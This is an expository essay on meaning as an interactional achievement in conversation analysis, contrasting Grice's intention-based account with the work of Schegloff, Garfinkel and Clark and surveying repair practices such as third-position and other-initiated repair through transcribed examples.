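# Meaning as an interactional achievement: conversation analysis, grounding and joint action

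## What does it mean to say that meaning is achieved in interaction?

Since the 1960s, sociologists, linguists and psychologists who study conversation have developed the view that participants settle what a speaker meant over several turns, where a turn is one person's talk before another takes over. One person speaks, another responds in a way that displays some understanding of what came before, and the first speaker lets that understanding stand or corrects it. Researchers call meaning of this kind an "interactional achievement". Most people suppose instead that a speaker means something at the moment of speaking, and that listeners then work out what it was. The idea of interactional achievement belongs to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context, where the dominant theories tie meaning to the speaker's intentions.

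A short exchange that the communication scholars Jacobs and Jackson published in 1983 illustrates the difference. Elder and Haugh (2018) analyse it turn by turn in *The interactional achievement of speaker meaning*. Chad, standing in a hallway and holding his 15-month-old son by the hand, greets Debbie and asks, "Are you going to be free from 1:30 to 2:30?" Debbie says "Yeah. I think so", and asks, "You want me to watch him?" Chad says "Yeah." She tells him she would love to, and he thanks her and promises to bring the boy round.

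By the end of the exchange, it is clear that Chad has asked Debbie to look after his son, although he never says so. It is less clear whether his opening question was already a request. Elder and Haugh say Debbie could have taken it as a plain question about her afternoon, a question about whether she was free to watch the boy, or a request that she watch him. The word "free" leaves open what she would be free for, and she might have answered differently if Chad had wanted to meet about a joint research paper. Her reply does not settle it either, because "Yeah. I think so" answers the plain question, and she treats the question as leading to a favour only in her follow-up.

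### Grice's answer

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the most influential account on which the speaker's intention fixes the meaning. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, begins by separating two uses of the word. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they mean it even when the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called meaning of the bus-bell sort nonnatural, and it takes in whatever people mean by their words. His analysis has three clauses. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* states them for assertions, a speaker means by an utterance that something is so if and only if the speaker intends

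1. to produce in an audience the belief that it is so;
2. the audience to recognise that intention;
3. this recognition to be the audience's reason for forming the belief.

Grice added the later clauses to exclude cases that a simpler definition would let in. The second excludes the case of a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder. He wants the detective to believe something, but he needs to keep that intention hidden, and he has not told the detective anything. For the third, Grice compared showing Mr X a photograph of Mrs X being too familiar with another man and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so his suspicion doesn't depend on recognising why someone showed it to him. The drawing might be a doodle, so it gives him a reason for suspicion only if he takes it as an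 attempt to inform him. Grice wanted to say that only the person with the drawing had meant something by it.

When a speaker wants something done, the intended effect is an action rather than a belief. So Chad's opening question was a request if, when he spoke, he intended to get Debbie to watch his son, to have her recognise this intention, and to have that recognition be her reason for doing it. But he may have intended only to find out whether she was free, and planned to ask the favour next if she was. Grice held that only what he called the primary intention bears on meaning, and not a further result that the speaker hopes will follow. If that was Chad's plan, he meant only a question, however obvious his hopes were.

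Either way, what Chad meant was settled before Debbie spoke. He need not have rehearsed it silently. Grice said explicitly that he did not want to fill talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thought that we judge what speakers intend much as we judge other conduct, by what people normally do and by the person's obvious purpose. If a man calls for a pump at a fire, for example, we assume that he does not want a bicycle pump. By the same test, the fact that the toddler was holding Chad's hand is evidence that Chad was making a request. Debbie's response may help an observer find out what Chad meant, but on this analysis it does not determine what he meant.

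Grice did allow that in a few very difficult cases, when we ask speakers afterwards what they meant, the answer is "more like a decision" about how to take the words and does not come from memory. His example is a philosopher asked to explain an unclear passage in his own work. Grice thought such cases too special to make a vital difference, but a defender of the interactional view will want to know how special they are.

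Philosophers have raised many objections to the three clauses. For example, a student who tells a teacher that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 means it, but does not intend the teacher to acquire a belief that the teacher already has. Objections like this apply to the kind of intention Grice required, not to the broader idea that some intention of the speaker's fixes the meaning. The interactional view casts doubt on that broader idea.

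### Three versions of the rival claim

Elder and Haugh trace how Chad and Debbie publicly reached an understanding. Chad's question made several understandings available, Debbie's follow-up picked one out, and Chad's "Yeah" confirmed it. Elder and Haugh call that understanding "operative" because Chad and Debbie treated it as settled and went on. They don't say what Chad first intended, which they think is hard to establish with certainty, and they warn that an analyst who credits him with a request from the start may be wrong. They also call the result "speaker meaning", which can be confusing because speaker meaning in Grice's sense is what a speaker intends an audience to recognise. The two would differ if, for example, Chad had only wanted to know whether Debbie would be around to talk about the paper, and then found her offer too good to refuse.

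That variant of the story helps to separate three claims that are easy to run together.

The most modest claim is the evidential one, that responses are evidence of a meaning that was already fixed. In *Pragmatic Inference*, Elder (2024) gives a practical reason for studying recipients' responses, which is that analysts have no direct access to speakers' mental states. Debbie's "You want me to watch him?" is evidence of how she understood Chad, and his "Yeah" is evidence, from someone better placed to know, of what he had meant. Grice could accept all of this, and also that the evidence can mislead. If Chad had the paper in mind, then he meant a question about the paper, Debbie misunderstood him, and his "Yeah" concealed the misunderstanding.

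According to the accountability claim, responses settle what others can hold a speaker to have said, whatever the speaker intended. Once Chad has said "Yeah", he has asked Debbie for an hour of her afternoon, and he cannot credibly claim later that it was her idea. Before that, he could have denied asking. Elder and Haugh give another case, in which the speaker does make such a denial. Sirl and his house guest Michael reach the bathroom door at the same moment, and Sirl asks what time Michael is leaving. Michael tells him and asks whether he is in a hurry. Sirl says "No, no. Just asking", but stays where he is. After two seconds of silence, Michael offers him the bathroom first, and Sirl accepts. On Elder and Haugh's reading, Michael has understood Sirl correctly, but Sirl has taken care that nobody can hold him to a request. The accountability claim is also compatible with Grice's analysis,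 since people can hold a speaker to something the speaker never meant.

On the stronger, constitutive claim, responses help make it true that the speaker meant one thing and not another. Schegloff, Ochs and Thompson wrote in 1996, in a passage quoted by Elder and Haugh, that meaning "lies not with the speaker nor the addressee nor the utterance alone". They placed it in the interaction, including the moment still to come. In the hallway example, this implies that when Chad finished his question there was not yet a complete fact about whether he had made a request. Debbie's offer and his acceptance completed it. Even in the variant where he was thinking of the paper, his private thought would not be enough to show that he had meant only a question. This conflicts with Grice, for whom the speaker's intentions at the time are sufficient.

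Elder and Haugh's position is hard to place among the three claims. They define the meaning they study by what speakers are accountable for, and they say they do not want to override existing theories, which suggests the accountability claim. Yet they also present their model as formal support for the passage from Schegloff, Ochs and Thompson. This ambivalence is common in the literature. Haugh (2008) wrote that being equivocal about intention, or even rejecting it, is arguably a central tenet of the approaches to pragmatics that start from society and interaction.

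### Conversation analysis

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from conversation analysis, which Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed within sociology in the 1960s. According to Goodwin and Heritage's *Conversation Analysis* (1990), linguists of the time followed Noam Chomsky in regarding actual talk as too disorderly to study, and worked on idealised sentences they invented. Conversation analysts instead recorded people talking in real situations, using video when the people were face to face. They distrusted invented examples, role play and experiments because these restrict what people do. Recordings also let other researchers re-examine the same few seconds with a different question.

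Conversation analysts work from transcripts. Each line has a number, and an initial or a name identifies the speaker. Square brackets mark where two people talk at once, a dash marks a word that the speaker cuts off, and a figure in round brackets gives the length of a silence in seconds. Authors often simplify their transcripts. The version of Chad and Debbie's exchange that Elder and Haugh print has no timings, so a reader cannot tell whether Debbie went straight from "I think so" to her offer. If she paused first and Chad let the silence pass, he would seem to have been waiting for someone to volunteer.

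Conversation analysts study sequences of turns rather than single sentences. Speakers build their turns from units, such as sentences, whose completion a listener can recognise, and someone else may start to talk when a unit is complete. Some turns call for a particular kind of response, as a greeting calls for a greeting and a question for an answer. Sacks and Schegloff called such a turn and its response an adjacency pair. They were describing a norm, which a count of how often answers follow questions would not capture. When someone doesn't return a greeting, people notice that the response is missing and draw conclusions about that person.

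A response displays an understanding of the previous turn because it has to fit that turn. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, shows how much a single word can display. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" has treated the other speaker's turn as finished, as a question that "yes" would not answer, and as a routine inquiry that does not call for a long story. Similarly, Debbie's "Yeah" treats Chad's turn as a yes-or-no question. Such displays are mostly by-products of responding, but Chad can still inspect Debbie's answer and, if he thinks she has misunderstood him, correct her in his next turn, a practice known as third-position repair.

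The understanding a person displays may differ from what they privately think. Elder and Haugh's model therefore distinguishes each participant's public understanding of an utterance from their private one. They point out that a speaker may let a misunderstanding pass because correcting it would be trivial or embarrassing, so the absence of a correction is weaker evidence of shared understanding than it seems.

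Goodwin and Heritage consider a silence that follows a turn that sounds complete. At first it is a gap between two turns. If the same speaker then adds something, it becomes a pause within a single turn, so a later event has changed what kind of silence it was. On the constitutive claim, later events can similarly affect what a speaker meant.

### Common understanding as an operation

As graduate students in the early 1960s, Sacks and Schegloff were in direct contact with the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied the methods by which people make sense of everyday life. In a sentence that Schegloff quotes, Garfinkel wrote that the right image of a common understanding is "an operation rather than a common intersection of overlapping sets". He was arguing against the idea that two people understand each other because their minds have the same contents.

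To show what was wrong with the older picture, Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, asked students to write down an ordinary conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers understood they were talking about on the right. One student reported telling his wife that their four-year-old son, Dana, had put a penny in a parking meter that day without being lifted up. She asked, "Did you take him to the record store?" The right-hand column explains that if Dana had fed a meter, the car must have stopped while he was in it. She knew about a stop at the record store and wanted to know whether it came before or after his father collected him from nursery school. The couple left nearly all of this unsaid, and each was willing to wait for further talk "in order to hear what had previously been talked about".

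Schegloff explains why Garfinkel thought the right-hand column could not capture the shared contents, however long it became. Different people spell out even a very simple sentence in different ways. Someone then has to show that the versions are equivalent, and that explanation raises the same difficulty. What people have in common must therefore be a procedure. Each takes a remark as pointing to something that both can be expected to know, and revises that reading as more talk comes in.

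People also insist on being allowed to make commonplace remarks without spelling out what they mean. Garfinkel had students ask people to clarify such remarks without explaining why, and 23 students reported 25 attempts. When one woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tyre, the student asked, "What do you mean, you had a flat tire?" She was stunned, then replied with hostility that a flat tyre was a flat tyre. Others asked whether the student was sick.

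These are students' own accounts, and the husband wrote the right-hand column for both parties, so we have only his report of what his wife understood. More importantly, the column gives a definite thought behind the husband's remark about the penny. Garfinkel's case is evidence against treating common understanding as a stock of matching contents, but it does not by itself challenge Grice, who was analysing what one person means. Schegloff brought the idea closer to Grice's subject. In his view, an analysis should leave room for the person who did or said something to intervene in how others come to understand it, so that speaker and recipient produce the understanding together.

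The other main source of the interactional view is the psychology of joint action, above all the work of Herbert Clark, who treats conversation as something people do together. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) take up the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's proposal about assertion. Under this proposal, when Ann tells Bob that she is leaving, her leaving becomes part of what they both take for granted, unless Bob rejects what she says. Their common ground is what they take themselves to know or assume together. Clark and Schaefer use "grounding" to mean establishing that something has been understood well enough for current purposes. On their account, Chad and Debbie must each do their part before they can count Chad's first turn as understood.

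## How do speakers find out that they have been misunderstood, and put it right?

Chad could compare Debbie's answer in the hallway with what he had been trying to say. The understanding that a response reveals is called a next-turn display. Speakers learn from these displays that a listener has misunderstood them, and English speakers, at least, have a fairly regular way of correcting the mistake.

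### What a response displays

Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows several things about how they understood the question, and Schegloff also looks at the next turn. If the questioner replies "That's good", they have treated "Fine" as complete, as an answer rather than a remark to somebody else, as good news, and as declining the chance to say more.

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, trace these displays to turn-taking. Anyone who might speak next has to listen to each turn, whether or not they are interested, to find out if the speaker is selecting them and what they are expected to do. If A complains to B, for example, A has selected B to speak next, and an apology is one suitable response. When B apologises, A can tell that B heard a complaint. A researcher with a recording can tell this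 too, which is why they say that turn-taking supplies a "proof procedure" for the analysis of turns. People who study novels lack this resource because readers don't reply to each sentence in the text.

"Proof" is a strong word for it. B's apology is good evidence that B took the turn as a complaint, or at least wanted to seem to. It is weaker evidence that A was complaining, and A may say in the next turn that B misunderstood.

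### Claiming to understand and showing it

A listener who says "I see" claims to have understood, but one who says something that makes sense only if they have understood gives the speaker a reason to believe it. Schegloff (1991), in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*, analyses a conversation in which a listener first claims to remember something and then demonstrates it. Two roommates in Los Angeles, M and N, are talking about N's boyfriend Stuart, who has been living on the East Coast. M asks what Stuart said on the telephone. N asks, "Didn't I tell you?" M says no, and N tells her, "He's coming." "Oh that's right", says M. So far she has only claimed to remember. A moment later she repeats this and adds that "he's going to Berkeley". N has not mentioned Berkeley in this exchange, so M must know it from elsewhere, most obviously from the earlier conversation she had forgotten.

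Saying "oh" is also a claim. Heritage (1984), in *A Change-of-State Token and Aspects of Its Sequential Placement*, argues that someone who says "oh" proposes that what they know or are aware of has just changed. Schegloff points out that "oh" does not necessarily reflect any event in the speaker's mind. He adds that M could have greeted N's news with "Oh how marvelous!", as though she had never heard it, and hidden that she had forgotten something important to her roommate.

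Even a response with almost no content can reveal a misunderstanding if it comes at the wrong moment. In the mid-1960s, a man called a New York radio show and told the host about a judge who had lost patience with contracts whose small print took away what the large print gave. The host said "mm hm" at intervals, as listeners do to let a storyteller continue. When the caller reached the judge's ruling, which he took to be the end of the story, the host said "mm hm" again. The caller could tell that the host was still waiting for the point, so he explained that the case might help a woman who had called the show a month before.

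### Correcting the listener in third position

Speakers and listeners deal with most trouble earlier than this. For example, Marcia is explaining to her former husband, Tony, why their son is flying home instead of driving. She says the top of their son's convertible was "ripped off". The phrase could mean that someone tore it or stole it, and she immediately adds, "which is to say somebody helped themselves". Tony checks his understanding in the next turn by saying "Stolen", and Marcia confirms it.

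Neither of these remedies works when the speaker and the listener both think the turn was clear, because the listener has no reason to ask anything and just responds. Schegloff gives an example from a civil defence headquarters, where Annie, the press relations officer, needs information for the media. She asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, "Which ones are closed, and which ones are open." He answers, "Most of 'em. This, this, this, this", pointing at a map. Annie says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." Zebrach says "Oh!" and, eight seconds later, asks whether she wants to know about the closed ones. She says "Mm hm", and he starts a list with Broadway.

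Zebrach's first answer would have been a good one if Annie had asked about shelters. He understood that she wanted information and that he should pick out items from a set, but he had the wrong set in mind. The word "ones" could refer to either set. Annie could see the misunderstanding only because he answered, and she dealt with it by going back to her own question. Zebrach then claimed a new understanding by saying "Oh!" and showed that he had one by naming Broadway, a road.

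This is third-position repair. Annie's question, which turned out to be the trouble source, is in first position, Zebrach's mistaken response is in second, and Annie's correction is in third. The positions need not be consecutive turns. A fire department dispatcher asked a caller for the house number, and the caller, apparently thinking of a telephone number, said "No phone. No." The dispatcher didn't catch this and said "Sir?" After the caller repeated that there was no phone, the dispatcher said, "No I mean the house number." The correction only has to follow a turn in which the listener has responded to the trouble source. On another radio show, the host refers to a kid who robs a store about a page and a half of transcript after a teenager's remark about kids who "rob", and the teenager corrects the host immediately.

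Schegloff finds that speakers build these corrections from up to four components, which nearly always come in this order: an initiation, an acceptance, a rejection and the repair proper. Speakers often leave some out, as Annie did when she used only a rejection ("I don't mean on the shelters") and a repair proper ("I mean on the roads").

Speakers usually begin the repair with "No". Schegloff thinks this "No" only sounds like disagreement, partly because the speaker goes on to deal with their own earlier words, not the other person's. People who disagree also tend not to open with a word like "no".

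Speakers include an acceptance almost only when the listener has taken their words as a complaint and has apologised or made an excuse. In one phone call, Bonnie invites Jim, her on-and-off boyfriend, to a New Year's Eve party at the last minute, and he won't commit. She tells him she isn't sure the party will happen, because so many people are saying maybe, and that this is bugging her. Jim apologises. "No, that's okay", she replies, and adds that she understands, since the party was a late idea.

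In the rejection, the speaker says how the listener has gone wrong. The speaker names either the wrong thing the listener picked out, as Annie named the shelters, or the action the listener wrongly thought the speaker was performing. Portia was trying to end a telephone call when her sister Agnes, who thought Portia was complaining again about their not meeting, began to make excuses. Portia told her, "I'm not asking you to come down." Speakers can usually see what else their words could convey well enough to name it.

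The order of the components follows from what speakers do with them. The initiation has to come first because speakers use it to warn the listener that the conversation is about to go back to something already said. The repair proper comes last because it gives the listener a new version to respond to, and the listener should be able to start as soon as it ends. The rejection has to go between them. Any acceptance has to come before the rejection, because once a speaker has denied complaining, there is no apology left to accept.

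Speakers seem to care about this order. The teenager on the radio show began his correction with "No", accepted the host's point by saying that he realised that too, and started the repair proper with "But I mean". He then broke off to put the rejection first, saying that he did not mean people who commit major crimes, and restarted the repair with "but I mean just the, you know, school vandalisms". Speakers depart from the usual order when following it would mislead the listener. Kathy had teased her dinner guests for getting dressed up to see her, and Reuben, who was wearing a suit, asked, "Don't you recognize my uniform?" She answered, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda was wearing a fancy dress." If she had begun with "No", Reuben would have heard her as rejecting his excuse.

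### What speakers do to the words that caused the trouble

In the repair proper, speakers occasionally repeat the same words more distinctly, but much more often they say "I mean" and change something. Schegloff describes four main operations.

Annie used contrast, distinguishing the roads from the shelters. In a reformulation, the speaker puts the same thing in different words. When a woman told a radio host that she had become afraid of driving over bridges, he asked what she was afraid of, and she said she didn't know. He reformulated the question as "What kind of fear is it?" He then used specification, in which the speaker offers particular cases that the earlier wording covered. He asked whether she was afraid that she would drive off the edge or that something would hit her while she was on the bridge. She answered, "Off the edge or something."

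Specification also helped the director of the civil defence headquarters during a hurricane. He asked Zebrach what the weather was like, and Zebrach gave him estimated gusts of 60 to 65 miles an hour, sustained winds and the beginning of a forecast. The director asked again, this time whether it was raining, or windy, or what. Zebrach protested that he had already said so, but now answered that it was windy and raining. He had understood the words of the first question but misjudged how technical an answer the director wanted.

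The fourth operation is explanation. A caller who suddenly found himself on the air started to introduce himself and broke off with "oh boy". The host laughed, apparently taking this for enthusiasm. The caller said "No" and explained that he had been listening to the commercial and was confused for a minute. The host stopped laughing and apologised.

Speakers have a separate way of dealing with a joke that is taken seriously, which is to say that they were joking. Ava asked her friend Bee, whom she had not spoken to for a long time, whether she had got a parking place that morning. Bee took the question seriously and tried to find out which place Ava meant. Ava then withdrew the question instead of clarifying it so that Bee could answer. "Oh just anyplace?", she said, "I was just kidding you", and they moved on to something else.

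These excerpts show that speakers have this practice and use it skilfully, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Schegloff writes of "most" cases and "the vast majority" without giving counts. He also warns that his account describes ordinary conversation and may not hold elsewhere, citing Graham Button's finding that third-position repair is absent from employment interviews. An applicant whom an interviewer misunderstands may therefore be unable to correct the misunderstanding the way Annie did.

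Some readers wondered whether Schegloff had overlooked corrections that do not fit the regular format. In the roommates' conversation, for example, M says "Oh that's right" to take back her earlier "No". Schegloff counts this as third-position repair because M is correcting her own turn and N's intervening turn prompted her to, although she uses neither an "I mean" nor a rejection. The trouble was M's memory, and N had not misunderstood her. The regular format occurs with mistakes about what the speaker was referring to or doing.

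Speakers can correct a misunderstanding only if they see what has gone wrong. A man rang a radio show about his suspended driving licence and mentioned that he worked in a driving school. The host, evidently wondering how an instructor could manage without a licence, asked what he did at school. The caller said "Excuse me?" The host repeated the question, and the caller asked what he meant by it. The caller could have said that he was not an instructor, but he did not yet know that the host thought he was. He found the question unclear, so he treated it, rather than his own earlier remark, as the source of the trouble. He saw the problem and explained only after the host said "Well you work at a driving school, right?"

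### When the listener notices first

Sometimes the person who misunderstood discovers the mistake. Just after the new year Marty, a visiting researcher, says to Loes, the receptionist who looks after the supplies, "Loes, do you have a calendar". She says "Yeah" and reaches for the one on her desk. She seems to think he wants to look up a date. Marty asks, "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?" Loes says, "Oh, you want one," and Marty says, "Yeah."

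Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. Marty asks a question (first position) and Loes responds (second). Marty then asks a further question (third), which does not fit the way Loes understood him. She announces a new understanding of his original question (fourth), without Marty having to tell her that she was wrong.

A listener can show a new understanding without stating it. At a family dinner, a mother has been talking about where she is going that evening, and she asks her son Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" People often ask such a question when they have news and want someone to ask for it. Russ takes it that way and asks, "Who." His mother says, "I don't know." Russ says "Oh" and begins to give names: probably Mrs McOwen, probably Mrs Cadry and some of the teachers. With "Oh" he claims to have changed his mind about what she was asking, and by giving names he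 shows that he now takes her question as a request for information.

Both kinds of repair give the listener another chance to respond to the original turn, so people can usually resume what they were doing. When a civil defence official rang the manager of a truck yard, a boy answered. The official said "Phil!" and the boy, who was also called Phil, said "Yeh." The official gave his own name and asked about requests for trucks, and the boy said, "Oh you want my daddy." Once the official confirmed this, the boy gave the response the caller needed, which was that his father was at a convention out of town.

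Speaker and listener can notice the same misunderstanding at the same time. In a therapy group for teenagers, the therapist, Dan, said that a boy named Al tended to pull one or two people to his side as part of his "power drive". Roger took this as criticism of his friend and said that he did the same thing himself. Dan answered, "Yeah. I'm not criticizing", and while he was still talking Roger said, "Oh you wanna talk about him."

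The evidence for fourth-position repair is thin. Schegloff had only a handful of cases and asks readers to treat his account with special caution. He expects such repairs to be rare, since people will have dealt with most misunderstandings by then. Some readers also disputed how he classified the calendar case, because they thought Marty was already correcting Loes when he asked about a wall calendar. Schegloff replies that Marty built his turn as a follow-up request, without any "No, I mean". He adds that even if Marty was correcting her about which calendar he meant, Loes then dealt with something else, whether he wanted to borrow a calendar or keep one. The second reply is better because it does not depend on how Marty phrased his question.

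### The repair space

These opportunities overlap because the conversation goes on while they are open. Schegloff sets them out for two people, A and B, who begin a conversation and exchange questions and answers for six turns. In other-initiated repair, the listener begins the repair, as Tony did with "Stolen".

| Turn | Speaker | If nothing is wrong | What the speaker could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
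| 1 | A | Question | No earlier turn to repair |
| 2 | B | Answer | Other-initiated repair of turn 1 |
| 3 | A | Question | Other-initiated repair of turn 2, or third-position repair of turn 1 |
| 4 | B | Answer | Other-initiated repair of turn 3, third-position repair of turn 2, or fourth-position repair of turn 1 |
| 5 | A | Question | Other-initiated repair of turn 4, third-position repair of turn 3, or fourth-position repair of turn 2 |
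| 6 | B | Answer | Other-initiated repair of turn 5, third-position repair of turn 4, or fourth-position repair of turn 3 or turn 1 |

At turn 3, for example, A can carry on with a new question, ask B to clarify the answer, or correct B's understanding of the original question. Every turn offers all three options, except at the very start of a conversation. A speaker who carries on has therefore passed up several chances to object, and others can take that as a sign that the speaker has noticed no misunderstanding.

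The same arrangement may help explain why people can manage with such imprecise language. Schegloff suggests that speakers can use ambiguous words and figurative expressions because listeners have ways of raising any problem that results. Annie could leave "roads" out of her first question and add it when Zebrach's answer showed that he needed it.

It is less clear how long a turn stays open to repair. Schegloff ties the opportunity to later talk that takes up the turn again, even days or weeks afterwards. Ekberg (2012), in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, argues that repair is available only within the sequence in which the trouble arose. Michelle, who coordinated home care for older people in Australia, telephoned Barry, one of her clients. She said that the last care worker to visit him was Emma, and he said it was Suzanne. After they had settled the arrangement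 she had called about, Barry said, "oh I thought you was talking about the grocery". They had been thinking of visits for two different services. Barry's remark explained the disagreement, but neither of them went back to revise an earlier answer, and Ekberg concludes from this that repair was no longer available. A single telephone call is weak evidence for so general a limit, but it does show that people can clear up a misunderstanding after they no longer need to.

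### Letting a misunderstanding stand

Speakers who notice a misunderstanding don't have to correct it. Ann tells her sister Betty on the telephone that Bud, Ann's husband, is out riding a bike. Betty infers that he "didn't go golfing then". Ann takes the remark to be about herself and says that she can't go in a boat for a long time, or play golf either. Betty says "Awww", a fitting response to a complaint, rather than saying that she meant Bud. A moment later she asks, "Bud wasn't playing golf?" Ann says no, and Betty says "Oh".

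Betty asks her question again as though for the first time, without telling Ann that there has been a mistake. She drops the word "then", which had tied her inference to what Ann was saying about the bike. She replaces "he" with "Bud", because Ann has since used "he" for someone else, possibly her doctor. She also moves her "oh" to the end, after Ann has confirmed what Betty had already worked out.

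Schegloff observes that a speaker who lets a misunderstanding pass in this way may appear to have endorsed it, and that people sometimes prefer this to correcting it. The sisters went ahead as if Betty's first remark was about Ann's golf, so that was its operative meaning. Betty's second question is good evidence that she had been asking about Bud's. If she had never asked again, a researcher would have had much less to go on. Ekberg also mentions studies in which listeners evidently noticed that a speaker had referred to the wrong person but said nothing, apparently to avoid holding up the conversation.

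A misunderstanding is more serious when nobody notices it. In the late 1960s a radio host and a caller were discussing whether the United States should withdraw from Vietnam, and the host brought up the Korean War as a comparison. Both began to say "there" without naming the country. The caller said American forces were there for the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam and asked where he had got "that cockeyed idea". By the end of the call they were nearly shouting, and the host told the caller to change newspapers. The caller later rang back with a page number from the *World Almanac*. They discovered the mistake, and the host apologised.

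Each man had responded to the other at every step, and each had a next-turn display to inspect. But a denial is a suitable response to a claim about either country, so the caller heard a sharp "No" as ordinary disagreement. Each thought the other was ignorant or bad-tempered. They found the mistake only because the radio show gave them a second conversation. Schegloff notes that the original call could easily have been the last time they spoke.

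### Does every display need another one?

A researcher who treats next turns as evidence for what earlier turns were doing looks at B's response to find out what A was doing. But B's response is also a turn, so by the same method the researcher needs the turn after it to find out what B was doing, and then the turn after that. Schegloff reports this objection from critics including Taylor and Cameron, who argued in a 1987 book that such analysis cannot avoid an infinite regress.

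One of his own excerpts illustrates the worry. Vic, a janitor in the Bronx, asks another janitor, James, whether he got his "thing" that day, meaning his income tax refund. James says that he keeps his thing with him all the time. Vic tells him, "I'm not talking about that", and a third man tells him the same. James then says that he knows what Vic means and is just kidding. His first reply looks like a misunderstanding on its own, but what he says later makes it look like a joke by someone who had understood. A suspicious researcher could still ask what would show that he really had been joking.

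According to Schegloff, after someone responds to a turn, the third and fourth positions give both parties an opportunity to object to the understanding shown in the response. If neither objects, a researcher may treat that understanding as effectively ratified. Schegloff concedes that this test is not foolproof, but he calls it a "substantial and compelling basis" for interpretation because participants rely on it themselves until something gives them a reason to reconsider.

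This is a good answer to the charge that the analysis can never end. Annie could decide that Zebrach had shelters in mind without waiting for another turn, because his words and his pointing at the map already meant something to her. If they had meant nothing until she responded, she could not have learned from them how he had taken her question. So the regress is a problem for the view that a turn gets all its meaning from the responses to it. It does not rule out the more moderate constitutive claim that responses partly determine what a speaker meant. But anyone who makes that claim has to accept that Zebrach's answer had some meaning before Annie replied, and it is then hard to deny that her question had some meaning before he answered.

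The answer is weaker on what an uncorrected understanding establishes. Betty corrected nothing, and neither did the two men on the radio until the second call, yet in both cases the displayed understanding differed from what the speaker was talking about. A researcher can infer the operative meaning from the absence of repair, but not whether it matches what the speaker intended, because the speaker may not have noticed the difference or may not have thought it worth mentioning.

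Researchers must also judge whether anyone objected, and the participants cannot make that judgement for them. Weber (2003), in *There Is No Objective Subjectivity in the Study of Social Interaction*, argues that analysts can see only the form of a turn, not what it is for, and that they recognise a repair because they already have some idea of what repairs look like. The argument over whether Marty was correcting Loes or making a further request supports this, since both sides were reading the same few lines. A researcher can reasonably begin by assuming that both parties accept an understanding that nobody corrects. This assumption is weakest where a correction would have been awkward or caused trouble, and there the researcher needs other evidence, such as Betty's second question about Bud.

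## How do listeners ask for clarification, and is it done the same way in every language?

Listeners who notice a problem can raise it themselves, as Tony did with "Stolen". This is called other-initiated repair. It is common, and linguists have compared how people do it in languages as different as Dutch, Lao and Argentine Sign Language.

### Leaving the correction to the speaker

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) gave the classic description of repair in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because people often go back over talk that contains no mistake, for instance when they stop to search for a name. People also leave real mistakes uncorrected. For example, when an Avon saleswoman says that a perfume "is the newest fragrances", her customer answers "Uh huh".

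One person often begins a repair and another completes it. Ken remarks that someone likes "that waiter over there". Al asks, "Wait-er?" Ken says, "Waitress, sorry", and Al replies, "That's better." Al evidently knows the right word, but he only points out the wrong one and leaves Ken to replace it. Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. They use "preference" as a technical term for the way conversation gives speakers more and earlier chances than listeners to make a correction, not for what people want.

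Speakers get the first chances to correct a problem in what they say because they can interrupt themselves, and listeners rarely interrupt them to point it out. Even after a turn has ended, listeners often wait slightly longer than they need to. One speaker says that a store has terra cotta floors, pauses, and then adds, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." If the speaker doesn't use the pause to correct the problem, the listener usually asks a question that lets the speaker fix it, as Al did.

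Listeners who do offer a correction tend to soften it. When Ben tells his companions to listen to the pigeons, Bill says, "Quail, I think." Schegloff and colleagues explain the "I think" by arguing that someone who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to respond, and should respond. Speakers therefore tend to treat a confident correction as disagreement. Parents seem to correct young children more freely, although the evidence was passing observation and a small amount of recorded talk.

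Schegloff and colleagues give no counts, and the pauses are ambiguous because a listener may be silent to give the speaker another chance or because he is still working out what he heard. Al's case is better evidence, because his "That's better" shows that he knew the answer when he asked.

### Three ways to ask

Schegloff and colleagues (1977) described several formats that English-speaking listeners use and ranked them by how precisely they locate the trouble. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues sort them into open requests, restricted requests and restricted offers. An exchange from the 1977 paper can illustrate all three. A speaker announces, "Oh Sibbie's sister had a baby boy." The listener asks "Who?", and the speaker says "Sibbie's sister."

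"Who?" is a restricted request. The listener indicates that the reference to a person was unclear and implies that the rest was clear, so the speaker only has to repeat the name.

If the listener had said "Huh?", which is an open request, the speaker would have known that something was wrong but not whether the listener had missed the name, the news or the whole sentence. Speakers usually respond by repeating everything, so they do nearly all the work.

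The listener could also have made a restricted offer, such as "You mean Sibbie's sister?" Because the listener has supplied a guess, the speaker can finish the repair with "Yeah" if it is right, but has to correct it if it is wrong. In another conversation, one person hints at "a physical answer" to a problem in the bathroom, and the other says, "You mean taking laxative at night." The first person replies, "No, suppositories."

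A listener whose first question doesn't clear things up usually asks a more specific one. In one conversation, a speaker says that a cousin "teaches there", and the listener asks, "Where." The speaker says "Columbia", the listener asks "Columbia?", and the speaker confirms it. Still unsure, the listener asks, "You mean Manhattan?" The speaker says no and mentions a big university that is in Columbia. The listener replies, "Oh in Columbia", having apparently been thinking of Columbia University in New York.

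The format a listener chooses can also suggest who is at fault and who knows more. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* examines this in Vietnamese conversation. Someone who asks "Who?" about Sibbie's sister may be admitting they didn't hear well or complaining that the speaker named someone they don't know.

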